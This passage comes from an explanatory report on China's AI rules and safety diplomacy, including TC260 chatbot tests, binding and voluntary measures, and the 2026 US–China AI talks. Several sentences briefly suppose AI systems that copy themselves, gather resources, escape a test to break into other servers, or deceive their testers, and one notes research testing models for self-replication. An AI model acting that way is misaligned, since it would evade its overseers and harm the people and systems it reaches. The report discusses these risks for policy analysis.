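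In February 2024, TC260 published a document setting out how to do the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

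| Test | Smallest question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

A company could pass the second test by having its chatbot refuse every question, so the third checks that the chatbot doesn't avoid subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture.

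A model can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for biased or vulgar text, but it would make little sense for instructions on making a nerve agent, where one correct answer could be enough to produce it. The list covers text that promotes terrorism, but none of the 31 risks concerns how much a model could help a terrorist, how well it can hack, or whether it would resist being switched off.

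The 2023 measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without registering it. Some researchers expect a loss of control to start during this kind of internal use. Uploading weights to an American website does not clearly count as offering a service in China either.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to give AI-generated content both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and mark suspected AI content that lacks a visible one. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Under these rules, a person would have to take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide. These measures may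 well prevent fraud and protect vulnerable users, but they do little to address catastrophic risks.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which causes some of the confusion about Chinese "AI safety". DigiChina points out that Chinese officials have their own long tradition of thinking about security. So a document with "AI safety" in its English title may be about pandemics or politically sensitive jokes.

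### Which rules touch catastrophic risk

| Measure | Status | Connection to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Bans terrorist content, but requires no test of dangerous abilities |
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding | Outside experts must review some highly autonomous systems |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Voluntary | Covers loss of control and weapons |
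| Incident reporting rules, 2025 | Binding | Would cover a serious cyberattack by an AI agent |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, 2026 | Binding | Commit the state to monitoring AI risks |
| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Draft | Could delay or stop some open releases, partly because of misuse |

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and it comes closest to the concerns of Western safety researchers. It covers the risks that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future AI systems could gather resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. The first version, published a year earlier, had already covered loss of human control. The second made preventing it one of the framework's principles, gave more attention to open-source models and proposed grading AI risks by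 severity. The framework is not legally binding and imposes no penalties.

The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into that law for the first time. They commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. They also raise the maximum fine for security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The article on AI does not require developers to run any new tests. It matters in practice because ministries can now cite a national law when they write more detailed rules.

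Since December 2023, China's lesser-known ethics measures have required organisations working on highly autonomous decision systems to get a second review from outside experts if the system could endanger people's safety or health. This is one of the few binding Chinese rules triggered by what a system can do on its own. The drafters seem to have had uses such as medicine and transport in mind, and the rule probably does not cover a general-purpose model still in training.

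Since November 2025, China's incident-reporting rules have required network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. Someone would probably have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, but nobody would have to report a model that merely deceived its testers.

The export controls proposed in October 2026 could be the strongest of these measures, but they would be limited as a safety rule because they would apply only to technology leaving China, not to dangerous models used inside the country.

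### The Action Plan and the cooperation organisation

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. The Chinese plan focused on international cooperation and help for developing countries, while the American plan focused on winning a race. The Chinese plan's safety proposals include shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, a global system for sharing information about threats, more research on how models work, and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

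The plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and Concordia AI could find no government body responsible for carrying it out. One part has moved forward. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the plan supported. UN members had agreed on the idea of both the year before, so China's plan deserves little of the credit.

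Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. It would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, close the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinate governance. Only the last goal touches on safety, in very general terms. At a ministerial meeting on AI cooperation that week with more than 30 countries and international bodies, a vice-minister invited governments to help design the organisation, but China announced no timetable. Xi Jinping was still promoting the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November.

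The details announced in 2025 describe a body more like a development agency than a safety regulator. It could still be useful, since many countries cannot test the models they import, but it would not restrain Chinese developers.

### Conviction or diplomacy

Some observers see all this as a real turn towards frontier safety, and their best evidence comes from documents written for Chinese officials. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, in a passage that also covered public safety and cybersecurity. The government's revised emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi discussed AI safety at a Politburo study session on public security. The government would have had little reason to put AI in its emergency plan if it only wanted to impress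 foreigners.

The warnings have also spread beyond the small group that built CnAISDA. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the Shanghai conference that AI that controls its own training could become impossible for humans to predict and control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. His institution advises the government and helps write its standards, so his views may end up in rules. Concordia AI suggests that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's description of disorderly AI competition as a "gray rhino" may also lead to action, because top officials seldom apply that phrase to a particular risk and have tended to act after using it in finance.

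The other reading is that China uses safety mainly to gain a place in international talks on AI. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the people behind CnAISDA, think the government backed it primarily to take part in global discussions. The official explanation of the party's 2024 decision listed jobs, privacy and international norms as the risks and did not mention an AI that escapes control. In March 2025 the legislature promised only more research on a possible AI law. Regulators had already softened their draft of the 2023 measures on generative AI to give development as much weight as safety.

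The diplomatic reading fits CnAISDA better, at least on its 2025 record. It fits China's research institutes badly, because Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for self-replication, which it didn't need to do to send a delegation to Paris. The government is in between. It has included catastrophic risk in its plans and voluntary guidance, but none of the binding rules above requires developers to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model.

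That failure is weak evidence of insincerity, though, because the US government has no such requirement either. China may also be able to act faster if it decides to. The CAC already has a register of models, a testing procedure and the power to refuse a launch, so it could add questions on biological weapons and hacking to its assessment without a new law. It would still need people who could judge the answers, and it would have to extend the rules to models that companies use internally or release as open weights.

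### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The 2026 AI talks between China and the US grew out of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the work on the American side.

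After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and China's State Council writes "AI". The White House had said the leaders agreed to use the new term. Neither text gives CnAISDA or CAISI a role.

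The agreement does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had proposed covering incidents that threaten national security. That would probably include an AI agent attacking a power grid, but it is less clear whether it would include a dangerous model being stolen from a developer or trying to escape during a test. Without a definition, each government can decide for itself what to report. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis, when one side needs to tell the other quickly that an attack was an accident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cites analysts who thought the summit's working groups could stop disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

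Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's Action Plan proposes the kind of UN-centred system he was rejecting, so the two governments can exchange information but are unlikely to agree on common rules soon.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump said they had agreed that it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

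Their agreement on military AI was more concrete, but Bessent described it in two ways. In one version, reported by AsiaOne, humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should start without a human. The second is much narrower and would allow a drone to choose its own targets once an operation had begun. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. He also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

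Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
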